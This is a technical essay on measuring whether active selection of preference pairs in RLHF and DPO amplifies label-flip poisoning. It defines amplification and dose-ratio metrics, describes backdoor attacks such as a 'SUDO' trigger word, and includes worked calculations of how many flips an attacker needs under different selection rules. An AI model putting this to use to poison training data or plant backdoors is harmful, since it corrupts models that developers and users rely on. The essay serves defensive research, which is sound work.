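# Measuring how much active query selection amplifies preference poisoning

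## Preference labels, active selection and poisoning

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, sees two outputs and marks the better one, and a training algorithm uses many such choices to make the model produce more of what the judges liked. The method suits goals that people can easily recognise but struggle to specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours as unusual as a backflip. Chatbot developers now use the same idea to make language models more helpful and less harmful.

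Preference labels cost money, so researchers have looked for ways to buy fewer of them. In active selection, an algorithm picks the pairs that look most useful and sends only those to be labelled. The developer often does not know the labellers, and some may deliberately give false labels, which is called poisoning. The question is whether active selection gives each false label more effect.

### From comparisons to a reward model

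For a language model, a preference pair consists of one prompt, two candidate responses, and a label that names the better response. The label gives an order and no distance. To get graded scores out of such answers, most pipelines use a model of paired comparison that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

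P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts: add ten to both rewards and every prediction stays the same. The model also expects honest judges to pick the worse response some of the time (27% of the time at a gap of 1), so a single strange label proves very little about the person who gave it.

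A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, its estimate of r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take a language model that has already gone through fine-tuning on good examples, put a layer on top that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average of

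−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that won and y_l the response that lost. Each pair pulls on the weights in proportion to how badly the current scores predict its label. With a predicted gap of 3, a label that agrees with the prediction gets a weight of 0.05, and a label that contradicts it gets 0.95.

To account for human error, Christiano and colleagues added to their model a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This assumption is reasonable for careless errors but fits deliberate lies badly, since a liar's wrong answers all point the same way.

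### Two routes to a policy

The reward model only scores text, and the policy is the system that writes it. There are two common ways to train a policy from preference labels.

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to raise the score. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. On this route, a corrupted label can reach the policy only through the reward model.

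Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy for a reward r is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply for a language model, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

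−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Training on this loss raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones, weighting each comparison by its prediction error, as before. The quantity β log(π / π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so a researcher can still measure how far a false label has moved the scores, even without a separate reward model.

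### One round of active selection

In the plain version of either route, a developer draws pairs at random, has all of them labelled, and then trains. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, replace this with a loop around DPO. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random, and have the current model write two completions for each.
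2. Compute a score for every pair. The rule that produces the score is the acquisition function.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the judge.
4. Add the new labels to those from earlier rounds and train the model again.

The loop repeats until the labelling budget runs out, which takes B/M rounds with a budget of B labels and M labels per round. In each round, Muldrew and colleagues start step 4 from the original weights and train on all the data collected so far, so first-round labels are used in every later fit. They used GPT-4 as the judge partly for its consistency. On 50 pairs submitted twice, it repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time, against about 60% for GPT-3.5.

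Implementations differ in where the pool of pairs comes from. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, search a fixed store of recorded behaviour for informative pairs. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, have the latest model write new responses in every round, arguing that a model cannot learn to write better answers from pairs that never improve. In both designs, an attacker's early false labels can change which pairs the algorithm selects later, and when the model writes new responses, they can also change which pairs exist.

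A fair comparison needs a control arm that differs from the active arm only in how it selects pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control for an online version of DPO. Both arms share the prompt pool, the starting model, the candidate generation method and the number of labels per round. One arm selects pairs by ranking the candidates, and the other draws from the same candidates uniformly at random.

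### Four ways to score a pair

*Predictive entropy* measures how unsure the current model is about the label. If p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, the score is h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues use the same term for the entropy of the model's completions, which is high for prompts to which the model might give many different answers. Their score is a property of the prompt and does not indicate which of two answers a judge would prefer.

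*Ensemble disagreement* needs several reward models that differ in their random starting weights or their training samples. If a share p of the models scores the first response higher, the disagreement score is p(1 − p), the variance of their votes. Christiano and colleagues chose video clips this way in 2017 and called the method a crude approximation.

*Expected information gain* is how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed how to compute it from predictions alone, as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. They call the method BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

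An example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives the first response a 51% chance of being preferred. The predictive entropy is almost its maximum of one bit, but the information gain is zero because every model makes the same near-even prediction. Now suppose half of the models give the first response a 95% chance and half give it 5%. The average is 50% and the entropy is one bit, but the information gain is 0.71 bits because one label would be strong evidence against half of the ensemble. Houlsby and colleagues point out that selecting by entropy alone can keep requesting labels in regions where the answers are simply noisy.

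*Gradient-based scores* estimate how training on a pair would change the model's weights. In ActiveDPO, Lin and colleagues take the gradient of the implicit reward for each of the two responses, call the difference g, and select the pair with the largest √(gᵀV⁻¹g). The matrix V accumulates the gradient differences of the pairs already selected. Using its inverse lowers the score of any pair that resembles one already selected, so the algorithm chooses more varied pairs. Lin and colleagues justify the score with an error bound for very wide fully connected networks, which they argue extends to language models.

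These scores do not all favour the same pairs, and some other popular scores conflict directly. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the informative pairs. They would skip a pair whose confidence interval for the reward gap is wide but entirely above zero, because its winner is clear, and label a pair with a narrower interval that straddles zero. Muldrew and colleagues prefer pairs with large predicted gaps, because they consider confident but wrong predictions the most valuable to correct. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise divides the field into margin-based and uncertainty-based selection. A finding about one active selection method therefore may not hold for another.

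### What an attacker can want from a label

The simplest attack on preference data is to flip a label, reporting the losing response as the winner. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) studies an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels but cannot change the text of the responses. The paper's examples of how an attacker could do this include fake accounts, malware on a real user's device, and payments to hired annotators. Screening is of limited help because preferences have no ground truth to check against, and a flipped label looks just like an unusual opinion.

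Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish label flips from data injection, in which the attacker adds new pairs. In both, the attacker tampers with a finished dataset. Under active selection, however, the dataset does not exist until the judges answer, and an attacker among them can lie only about the questions the algorithm sends.

Preference poisoning differs from ordinary noise because it is intentional. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts adversarial flips with random errors from annotation mistakes and limited expert involvement. Deliberate flips have roughly three kinds of aims.

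In targeted harm, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the attacker promotes or demotes a chosen set of outcomes. A seller might want one product to outrank its rivals, and a propagandist might want a chatbot to rate accurate vaccine information below the alternatives. Yang and colleagues formalise a more ambitious version, in which the attacker picks an entire target policy and looks for the fewest label flips that bring the trained policy within a set distance of it.

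General degradation means making the model worse overall. Wu and colleagues note that most earlier work on flipped labels in classifiers assumed this goal, with the attacker trying to maximise prediction error. Such an attack is hard to hide because it lowers accuracy on held-out comparisons.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe an annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in a secret word, such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful response as the better one. If the attack works, anyone who adds the word gets harmful answers, while the model behaves safely for everyone else and passes ordinary tests. This annotator both writes the prompts and judges the responses, which is more power than Wu and colleagues allow. The trigger can also be a subject.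 In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), prompts related to AI make the model express a negative view of AI that the user never requested.

### Why the effect could go either way

Active selection could amplify poisoning because the algorithm requests labels only for the pairs that an acquisition function ranks as most informative. A false label then has more influence on the model, and there are fewer honest labels on similar pairs to counteract it. The amplification factor is the extra harm that corrupted labels do under active selection, divided by the extra harm they do under random selection with the same budget. Without other effects, it would exceed one.

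A query that is informative to the learning algorithm may be of little use to an attacker. Measures of informativeness assume that the answer comes from the kind of judge the algorithm's model describes. Expected information gain, for instance, is an average over the answers that the current model predicts. It gives the likely size of a change in the parameters, but not whether that change serves the attacker. Someone who wants to promote one product gains little from an influential label on an unrelated question.

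The choice of score also matters, but it is unclear without testing whether poisoning has more effect at near-ties or where the true gap is wide. An attacker who always names the worse response changes nearly every label when the gap is wide, but at a near-tie will often give the same answer as an honest judge. However, a few labels at a near-tie can settle which response the model ranks first.

The selection rule can also affect how many corrupted labels enter the dataset. An annotator who answers a fixed share of all questions corrupts the same share under either rule. But if a backdoor attacker writes prompts containing a trigger, those prompts must be selected before anyone labels them. A rule that rewards novelty might score them highly because the trigger is unfamiliar, while a rule that looks for near-ties might never select them.

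Active selection can also help correct a false label or shield it from correction. If a false label leaves an ensemble divided over similar pairs, a disagreement score will send more of those pairs to the judges, most of whom are honest. ActiveDPO's matrix V accumulates the gradients of pairs already labelled without recording the answers, so a false label counts as coverage just as a true one does, and similar pairs drop in the ranking before an honest judge has seen them. Random selection keeps drawing pairs similar to the falsely labelled one at the same rate as any others.

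## How to define and calculate amplification

Active selection can increase a false label's influence in some ways and reduce it in others, so the net effect has to be measured. Poisoning research has no standard measure for it. The definitions below adapt dose-response analysis from pharmacology, where researchers give a drug in different amounts, record the effect of each amount, and compare drugs by their curves. Here the dose is the number of corrupted labels, and the curves compared show the same attack on an active learner and on a learner that draws its pairs at random.

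### Excess harm and the amplification factor

Let S_s(n, k) be the harm that a model shows after training on n labels, where s is the selection rule (active or random) and k is the attacker's allowance, the number of labels the attacker may corrupt. The harm score could be the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Some of that score has nothing to do with the attack, because an honestly trained chatbot will also recommend the attacker's product now and then. Excess harm subtracts this part:

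E_s(n, k) = S_s(n, k) − S_s(n, 0).

The second term comes from a separate training run with the same rule and the same budget, but with honest labels. The amplification factor is then

A(n, k) = E_active(n, k) / E_random(n, k).

A factor above 1 means active selection makes the attack more harmful, and a factor between 0 and 1 means it gives some protection.

In an invented example, a developer buys 2,000 labels in each arm, and an attacker corrupts 20 of them. The attack succeeds in 30% of test cases under active selection and 17% under random selection. Without an attack, the rate is 4% in both arms. Excess harm is therefore 26 points in the active arm and 13 in the random arm, which gives an amplification factor of 2.0. Dividing the raw rates gives 30/17 = 1.76, which is too low because each rate includes four points that the attack did not cause. The error grows with the baseline. With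 a baseline of 14% and the same excess harm, the raw rates would be 40% and 27%, and their ratio only 1.48.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, uses the same subtraction. Its attack success score for product placement is how often a poisoned model mentions the target brand minus how often a clean model trained with an identical setup does. One clean model is enough when the dataset is fixed, but comparing selection rules requires a clean model for each arm, because the two rules lead to different honest labels and the resulting clean models may behave differently. If active selection alone had raised the baseline to 10% in the invented case, its excess harm would be 20 points and the factor would be 1.5.

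Early false labels change later selections, so the two runs within the active arm will also query different pairs. Excess harm includes this effect, as it should, because a real attack would also cause it.

### The dose ratio

A defender may care more about how many labels an attacker needs. Let k_s(h) be the smallest number of corrupted labels with which excess harm under rule s reaches a level h. The dose ratio is

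D(h) = k_random(h) / k_active(h).

In the invented case, 20 flips bring the active arm to 30% attack success. If the random arm needs 50 flips to reach the same rate, the dose ratio is 2.5. This is higher than the amplification factor of 2.0 because the random arm's curve flattens. Its first 20 flips add 13 points, and the next 13 points take another 30 flips. The two measures agree only if harm in the random arm rises in proportion to the number of flips.

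In pharmacology, Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, define the ratio of equally effective doses separately at each level of effect. The ratio is constant only if the two curves are identical up to a rescaling of the dose axis, which they call a central but rare case. A single dose ratio for active selection therefore describes only one level of harm, and a study should give the ratio at several levels or show the whole curves. If the curves have different ceilings, *Additive Dose Response Models* notes, some doses of one drug have no equivalent dose of the other. Similarly, if random selection never lets the attack succeed more than 25% of the time, no number of flipped labels will reach 30%, and the study should report the number needed as "more than the largest number tested".

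The level h should also be absolute. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* distinguishes relative effective doses, which refer to a percentage of the distance between a curve's own lower and upper limits, from absolute ones, which refer to the full scale from 0 to 1. It considers absolute doses usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes, and attack success is such an outcome. A relative dose could also hide most of the amplification. Suppose an attack starts from zero in both arms and can reach 80% success under active selection and 20% under random selection. If 30 flips take each arm halfway to its own ceiling, the relative dose ratio is 1, although the attack succeeds 40% of the time in the active arm and 10% in the random arm.

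The number of flips an attack needs also depends on the attacker's skill. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target, and gives a method for reducing the flips in a poisoned dataset without changing the resulting reward function. If the attack were efficient in one arm and clumsy in the other, the dose ratio would have little to do with selection. An experimenter can use the same attack procedure in both arms or let the attacker optimise separately against each, which takes more work but is closer to what a well-informed attacker would do.

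### Exposure and potency

So far every corrupted label has reached the training set. Often some will not, because the selection rule never asks for them. Let m_s be the number of corrupted labels that enter training under rule s. This number is the exposure, and excess harm divided by exposure is the potency. The amplification factor splits into two ratios:

A = (m_active / m_random) × [(E_active / m_active) / (E_random / m_random)].

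The first ratio compares exposure and the second compares potency. Pharmacologists use "potency ratio" for the dose ratio defined above, so the term could confuse readers from that field. In the invented case, 20 corrupted labels entered each arm, so the exposure ratio is 1. The whole factor of 2.0 comes from potency, at 1.3 points of excess harm per corrupted label compared with 0.65.

In a variation on the invented case, the developer draws 2,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000 in which 200 labels are already false. Random selection collects about 20 false labels, because they make up 1% of the pool. Active selection collects 60, because it more often picks the kind of pair that the attacker tampered with. Excess harm is 39 points in the active arm and 13 in the random arm. The amplification factor (39/13) and the exposure ratio (60/20) are both 3. Potency is 0.65 points per false label in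 both arms, so active selection collected more false labels without making each one more harmful.

Exposure and potency need different defences. If the problem is exposure, a developer can check the selected pairs for false labels or have those pairs labelled twice. When potency is the problem, the same number of false labels does more damage, and the developer may have to change the acquisition function or the way the model learns from its labels.

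The split is arithmetically exact, but the potency ratio isolates the effect of better-placed labels only if harm grows in proportion to exposure. Fu and colleagues found faster growth for Phi-2, a small language model. Their fitted curve is log f = 93.94r − 7.22, where f is the frequency with which the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the dataset. On this curve, poisoning 1% of the data adds about 0.11 percentage points to the frequency and poisoning 3% adds about 1.15, so tripling the poisoned labels increases the harm about tenfold. If active selection merely tripled exposure from 1% to 3%, the exposure ratio would be 3 and the potency ratio about 3.4, even though no label was better placed than before. To separate the effect of placement from that of exposure, an experimenter has to rerun the random arm at the higher exposure.

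### What selection can change for four kinds of attacker

If a fixed share of annotators is malicious, say 1%, and the developer assigns questions to annotators at random, each arm acquires an average of 20 corrupted labels in 2,000. Selection changes only which questions the malicious annotators answer. The number of corrupted labels varies by chance, and about a third of runs will have fewer than 16 or more than 24. Equal exposure depends on random assignment. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) found that how labellers are assigned and how queries are selected both affect how much label noise a dataset contains. If a developer sends the hardest pairs to a few specialists, and an active learner asks for many hard pairs, a malicious specialist will answer a larger share of the questions.

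Exposure here counts every label the attacker set, including those that match the honest answer. Recording the number of flips is also useful. An active learner that tends to query near-ties may acquire the same 20 corrupted labels but far fewer flips, because a liar's answers on near-ties often match honest ones.

*Errors already in a labelled pool.* Many experiments on active selection hide the labels of a finished dataset and reveal them when the algorithm selects a pair. Zhao and Jun test their method this way and point out that each dataset is one fixed realisation of the label noise. An attacker who flipped labels in such a dataset before the experiment would have no further decisions to make. The selection rule would determine how many flips the learner encounters, so either arm could encounter more of them. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026), a study of honest errors, gives both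 arms the same map of wrong labels, so exposure can differ only because the arms query different examples. A poisoning experiment could use the same design.

A dishonest annotator may have a fixed number of labels to flip. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) describes an attacker who sees each selected pair and its true preference before deciding whether to flip the label, up to a total of C flips. The paper calls this a strong adversary, and calls an attacker who must decide before seeing the pair a weak one. If the attacker uses all C flips, exposure is the same in both arms, but the pairs available to flip differ. Random selection might show a dishonest seller 30 pairs in 2,000 that involve the seller's product. An active learner might show 300 because its predictions about the product are uncertain, or five because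 they are already confident. With only five, a seller with 20 flips has 15 left over and can use them on irrelevant pairs or leave them unused. Leaving them unused lowers exposure.

In a planted-item attack, the attacker adds material to the unlabelled pool and waits for the algorithm to select it. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who embeds a hidden pattern in a few unlabelled images, choosing and altering them so that the model will be uncertain about them. Honest annotators then label the images. Because the labels are correct, k has to count planted items rather than false labels, and m has to count the planted items that the learner selects. Selection can greatly change exposure here, and the attacker can work to increase it.

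The amplification of planted prompts depends largely on whether the algorithm selects prompts or only responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method that goes through all its training prompts in turn and generates sixteen responses to each. It then requests a preference label for the two responses whose comparison produces the most disagreement among an ensemble of reward estimates. Every prompt gets a label, so a planted prompt would be as certain to enter training as under random selection. The algorithm could affect only which responses the judge compares. A method that ranks prompts before responses could also change how often planted prompts are labeled.

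### Three ways to match the arms

When the arms are matched on *labels bought*, both buy n labels and face an attacker with the same allowance. Oh and colleagues match their arms this way, without an attacker, to test a rule that filters by policy uncertainty and then by reward margin. This is the natural comparison for a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know whether active selection makes poisoning worse, and the amplification factor uses it by default. It counts exposure and potency together because both harm the developer.

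*Corrupted labels acquired.* To isolate potency, an experimenter can give both arms the same number of corrupted labels in training. This happens automatically if the annotator always flips 20 labels. If the errors are already in a pool, the experimenter has to raise the error rate in the random arm until it acquires as many as the active arm. In the invented case where the active arm acquires 60 corrupted labels and the random arm 20, this means corrupting 3% of the random arm's pool instead of 1%. This comparison helps explain amplification but is poor for estimating risk, because the random arm faces an attacker who can corrupt three times as many labels.

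Matching the final count of corrupted labels also does not control when each arm acquires them. A corrupted label from the first round can influence every later query, while one from the last round affects only the final model. Two arms with 60 corrupted labels each may differ simply because one acquired them earlier. Uy, who matches exposure on average at the end of training, mentions this as a limitation.

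Developers often use active selection to buy fewer labels, so the fair comparison for them is between two models with equal clean performance (performance without an attack), even if one needed much less data. Suppose an active learner needs 1,000 labels to match a random learner with 2,000. An attacker who flips 20 labels then controls 2% of the active learner's data and 1% of the random learner's. The attacker's share doubles even if each flipped label has the same effect. An attacker who controls a fixed share of annotators doesn't gain this advantage, because the number of corrupted labels falls with the budget.

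The gap could be much wider. Asghari and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. If an attacker flips 200 labels, that reduction would raise the corrupted share from 0.1% to at least 1%. But the method also updates the model continuously and adds a small positive constant to the training signal, so selection alone does not account for the tenfold reduction. Whether the share or the count of corrupted labels matters more depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that the number of preference pairs an attacker must inject into an offline dataset grows linearly with the dataset's size. For such an attack, using a tenth as many honest labels means the attacker also needs only a tenth as many injected pairs.

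A third arm can separate the effect of a smaller dataset from the effect of selection. It uses 1,000 labels on randomly selected queries, with the same 20 flips. If its excess harm is as large as the active arm's, the cause is training on less data, and any other technique that saves labels would create the same problem.

Matching on clean performance also requires choosing a metric and a target. Uy found that on one dataset uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) but made the model worse at ranking cases, so models matched on one metric would not have matched on the other. In Zhao and Jun's experiments, a method based on covering the space of comparisons did well early and then struggled to improve, while uncertainty sampling lagged at first and later caught up with the best. The number of labels that active selection saves, and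 hence the attacker's gain in share, can therefore depend on the target chosen.

### What to measure: labels, reward models and policies

*Attack success per label* is the excess attack success rate divided by the number of corrupted labels that entered training. It is potency with harm measured by the attacker's goal, and it allows comparisons between arms with different exposure. It is an average, so one more corrupted label might raise the attack success rate by much more or much less.

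*Reward-model shift* shows whether the attack has changed the scores, even if the final model still behaves normally. One measure uses the margin on target pairs, r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b), where y_a is the response the attacker favours and y_b is its rival. The shift is the margin after poisoning minus the margin in the clean run. Reward models from different runs can have different scales, so the shift should be divided by the spread of margins on ordinary pairs. After DPO, the implicit reward can replace r. Margins reveal changes that accuracy misses, because accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero.

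Accuracy on clean held-out pairs measures how much the attack degrades the model beyond its target pairs. If this accuracy stays normal despite a large shift on target pairs, the attack is effective and hard to notice. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary test pairs even when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

Rank agreement measures how much poisoning changes the order of responses, which is broader than its effect on the target pairs and more detailed than its effect on the average. If the clean and poisoned reward models each rank sixteen responses to one prompt, there are 120 pairs to compare. If the models order 108 pairs the same way and 12 in opposite ways, Kendall's rank correlation is (108 − 12) / 120 = 0.8. Two clean models with different random starts will not agree perfectly either, so their agreement is the baseline.

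*Policy behaviour* is what users encounter. Besides the attack success rate, it includes behaviour on ordinary prompts and general quality. Fu and colleagues' stealthiness score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the poisoned and the clean model on prompts without the trigger. For general quality, Asghari and colleagues use a win rate, which is a simulated judge's estimated probability of preferring the trained model's answer to a baseline model's, averaged over 1,000 held-out prompts. The judge in a poisoning experiment must be independent of the poisoned reward model, which would give high scores to the behaviour that the attacker trained it to reward. Rando and Tramèr scored answers with a reward model trained on clean data, and removed the trigger word from the prompt first so that only the answer could affect the score.

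An amplification factor needs to state which outcome it refers to, because effects on the reward model may not carry over to the policy. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor appeared in the policy only at around 5%. If active selection doubled exposure from 1% to 2% in their setting, the reward model would probably be corrupted in both arms and the policy in neither. Doubling exposure from 3% to 6% would take the policy past the level at which the backdoor emerged. A factor for reward-model shift is therefore weak evidence about what the final model will do.

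### When the ratios break down

The amplification factor is unstable when the attack has almost no effect in the random arm. With 26 points of excess harm in the active arm, the factor is 26 if the random arm shows one point and 52 if it shows half a point, and the random starting weights could easily cause that half-point difference. If the random arm happens to do slightly better with the attack than without it, the factor is negative and meaningless. This is likely to be a common problem, because experimenters want to test small numbers of corrupted labels, which often have no visible effect on a policy. The difference E_active − E_random remains well defined in these cases, and repeated runs can show how much it varies by chance.

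Saturation causes the opposite problem. If the attack succeeds 96% of the time in both arms, the factor is about 1, even if the active arm needed only a tenth of the corrupted labels. This can happen at low poisoning rates. In the presence of the trigger, the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model fell from 73.3% to 42.5% with 0.5% poisoned data, to 28.2% with 5%, and to 27.2% with 10%. At 5% or above, doubling one arm's exposure could leave accuracy almost unchanged. The dose ratio, measured at a level of harm below the ceiling, would still show the difference between the arms.

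Both failures come from relying on a single dose. An experiment that tests several values of k, including some with no visible effect and some near the ceiling, can locate the range in which the ratios are meaningful. It can also show whether the curves cross. Active selection might make the first few false labels more harmful but limit the damage from later ones by querying the disputed pairs more often. In that case, a factor calculated at one value of k would indicate either amplification or protection, depending on the value chosen.

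## What theory predicts for a single flipped label

The effect of one false label can be calculated by hand if the reward model is simple enough. The calculation below assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, which is not true of any language model. It still shows how a selection rule changes the effect of a flipped label, and why two active rules can change it in opposite directions.

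### One flip in a linear reward model

Describe each response by a list of d numbers, such as its length, its politeness and how prominently it mentions a brand. Let the reward be a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights θ. For a pair of responses A and B, let z be A's list minus B's. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a probability p = σ(θ·z) of winning. Let y be 1 if the label names A and 0 if it names B. The loss on the pair is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to θ is

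(p − y) z.

A label for A therefore contributes (p − 1)z and a label for B contributes pz, so flipping the label changes the contribution by z, whatever the value of p. The two weights are 0.05 and 0.95 at a predicted gap of 3, and 0.5 each at a tie, but they add up to 1 in both cases. For the same z, flipping the label on an obvious case therefore pushes the parameters no harder than flipping it on a close one.

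Yang and colleagues prove the same property for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. In this case, the shift is βz. An attacker can then plan flips before training by looking for vectors that add up to the required total.

How far the parameters move depends on the other labels. At the fitted θ, the gradients of all n labels sum to zero. Flipping a label from A to B adds z to that sum, and θ has to move until the rest cancel it. A small change δ in θ changes the sum by Hδ, where

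H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

summed over all the labels. Setting Hδ + z = 0 gives δ = −H⁻¹z. The matrix H is the curvature of the loss, and it acts like the stiffness of a spring: the same push moves a stiff spring less. The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate when the shift is too small to change the predictions much.

An attacker usually wants to change the ranking of some other pair. If that target pair has feature difference t, the flip changes its margin by −tᵀH⁻¹z. The flip can change the target's margin even if the two pairs have no features in common, because labels on pairs that differ in both sets of features link the two sets in H.

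### Curvature and leverage

A selection rule affects this result in two ways. It determines H, and it determines which pairs the attacker gets to answer.

Near-ties add the most curvature. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at an exact tie, 0.20 at a reward gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. A label on an exact tie therefore adds more than five times as much curvature as a label on a pair with a gap of 3 and an equally long z. A learner that mostly queries near-ties builds up curvature in the directions those pairs cover, so later flips in those directions move its fit less.

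Selection by leverage has the opposite tendency. The leverage of a pair is zᵀH⁻¹z, the amount by which a flip would move that pair's own margin. It is high when few earlier labels cover the direction of z. ActiveDPO's score has the same form, but replaces H with a matrix V that leaves out the factor p(1 − p). Both rules ask the judge about the pairs whose labels, true or false, would move the fit most. If the judge deliberately mislabels a pair unlike any other in the data, no other label offsets the false one.

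This advantage to the attacker shrinks as labels accumulate. If the labels cover all d directions and the fit has no penalty term, the sum of leverage times p(1 − p) over the training set is d, whatever rule chose the labels. Selection can only change how this total is spread among them. A rule that keeps choosing the pair with the largest product tends to even the products out, because each new label lowers the leverage of similar pairs. Leverage selection therefore exposes the learner most when a flip comes early, or when the budget runs out before honest labels on similar pairs arrive.

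### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each response has two features, helpfulness and brand prominence. Honest judges care only about the first, so the true reward vector is (3, 0). An attacker wants the model to value the brand as well. Every z has length 1, so p = σ(3 cos φ), where φ is the angle between z and the reward vector.

The attacker needs to move θ perpendicular to the reward vector, in the direction of the brand feature. A label's curvature in that direction is p(1 − p) sin²φ. At φ = 90°, the responses tie and the label contributes 0.25. At 60° it contributes 0.149 × 0.75 = 0.11, at 30° only 0.016, and at 0° nothing. Random selection averages 0.084 per label over all angles, compared with 0.25 for a learner that selects only ties.

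One flip on a pair at a right angle therefore shifts the brand weight by 1/(0.084n), or about 12/n, under random selection, and by 4/n when all the labels are on ties. For example, if the brand wins 50 of 100 tied pairs, one flip makes the split 51 to 49 and moves the fitted weight from 0 to ln(51/49) = 0.040, which is 4/100.

Pure uncertainty selection therefore reduces the effect of a flip to a third of its effect under random selection. With 2,000 labels, an attacker who wants a brand weight of 0.1 needs about 17 well-placed flips against the random learner and 50 against the learner that queries ties.

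That attacker picks the best pairs to flip, but a dishonest annotator usually answers whatever arrives. Suppose this annotator always votes for the response with the more prominent brand. On a tie, an honest judge would give the same answer half of the time, so only half of the dishonest answers change the label. Random selection gives the same rate on average, but many of the answers fall on pairs that differ little in brand prominence. The average shift per dishonest answer is about 3.8/n under random selection and 2/n on ties. Querying ties therefore still reduces the shift, but by closer to a half than two thirds.

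Selecting pairs with large predicted gaps has the opposite effect. Muldrew and colleagues prefer such pairs, and an extreme version of their rule would select only pairs within 10° of the reward vector. Labels on these pairs show clearly that helpfulness matters but give almost no information about the brand.

| Pairs that the learner buys | Curvature across the reward vector, per label | Shift from the best-placed flip | Average shift from one dishonest answer |
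|---|---|---|---|
| Random angles | 0.084 | 12/n | 3.8/n |
| Ties only | 0.25 | 4/n | 2/n |
| Within 10° of the reward vector | 0.0005 | 370/n | 93/n |

Here the best-placed flip has about 30 times as much effect as under random selection, and the average dishonest answer about 25 times. The honest learner also does badly, with a random error in its brand weight 13 times as large as under random selection, which a developer might notice. Muldrew and colleagues' actual algorithm is much less extreme because it can only choose among pairs the model generates, so the last row shows the direction of the effect but does not estimate its size.

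Querying only exact ties adds no curvature along the reward vector, so the labels cannot determine whether its length is 3 or 30. With pairs up to 10° away from a tie, one flipped label can change the length by about 72/n, compared with at most 28/n under random selection. This does not change how responses are ranked, but it matters in RLHF because the length sets how strongly the reward is weighted against the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

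### What the example leaves out

The formula is least reliable in early rounds, where leverage selection looks most dangerous. With 20 labels, it predicts a shift of 0.6 from one flip under random selection, which is too large for a first-order approximation. The learner also does not yet know the reward vector, so its apparent ties may not be real. If the first few labels agree perfectly, the best-fitting weights are infinite and H is close to zero.

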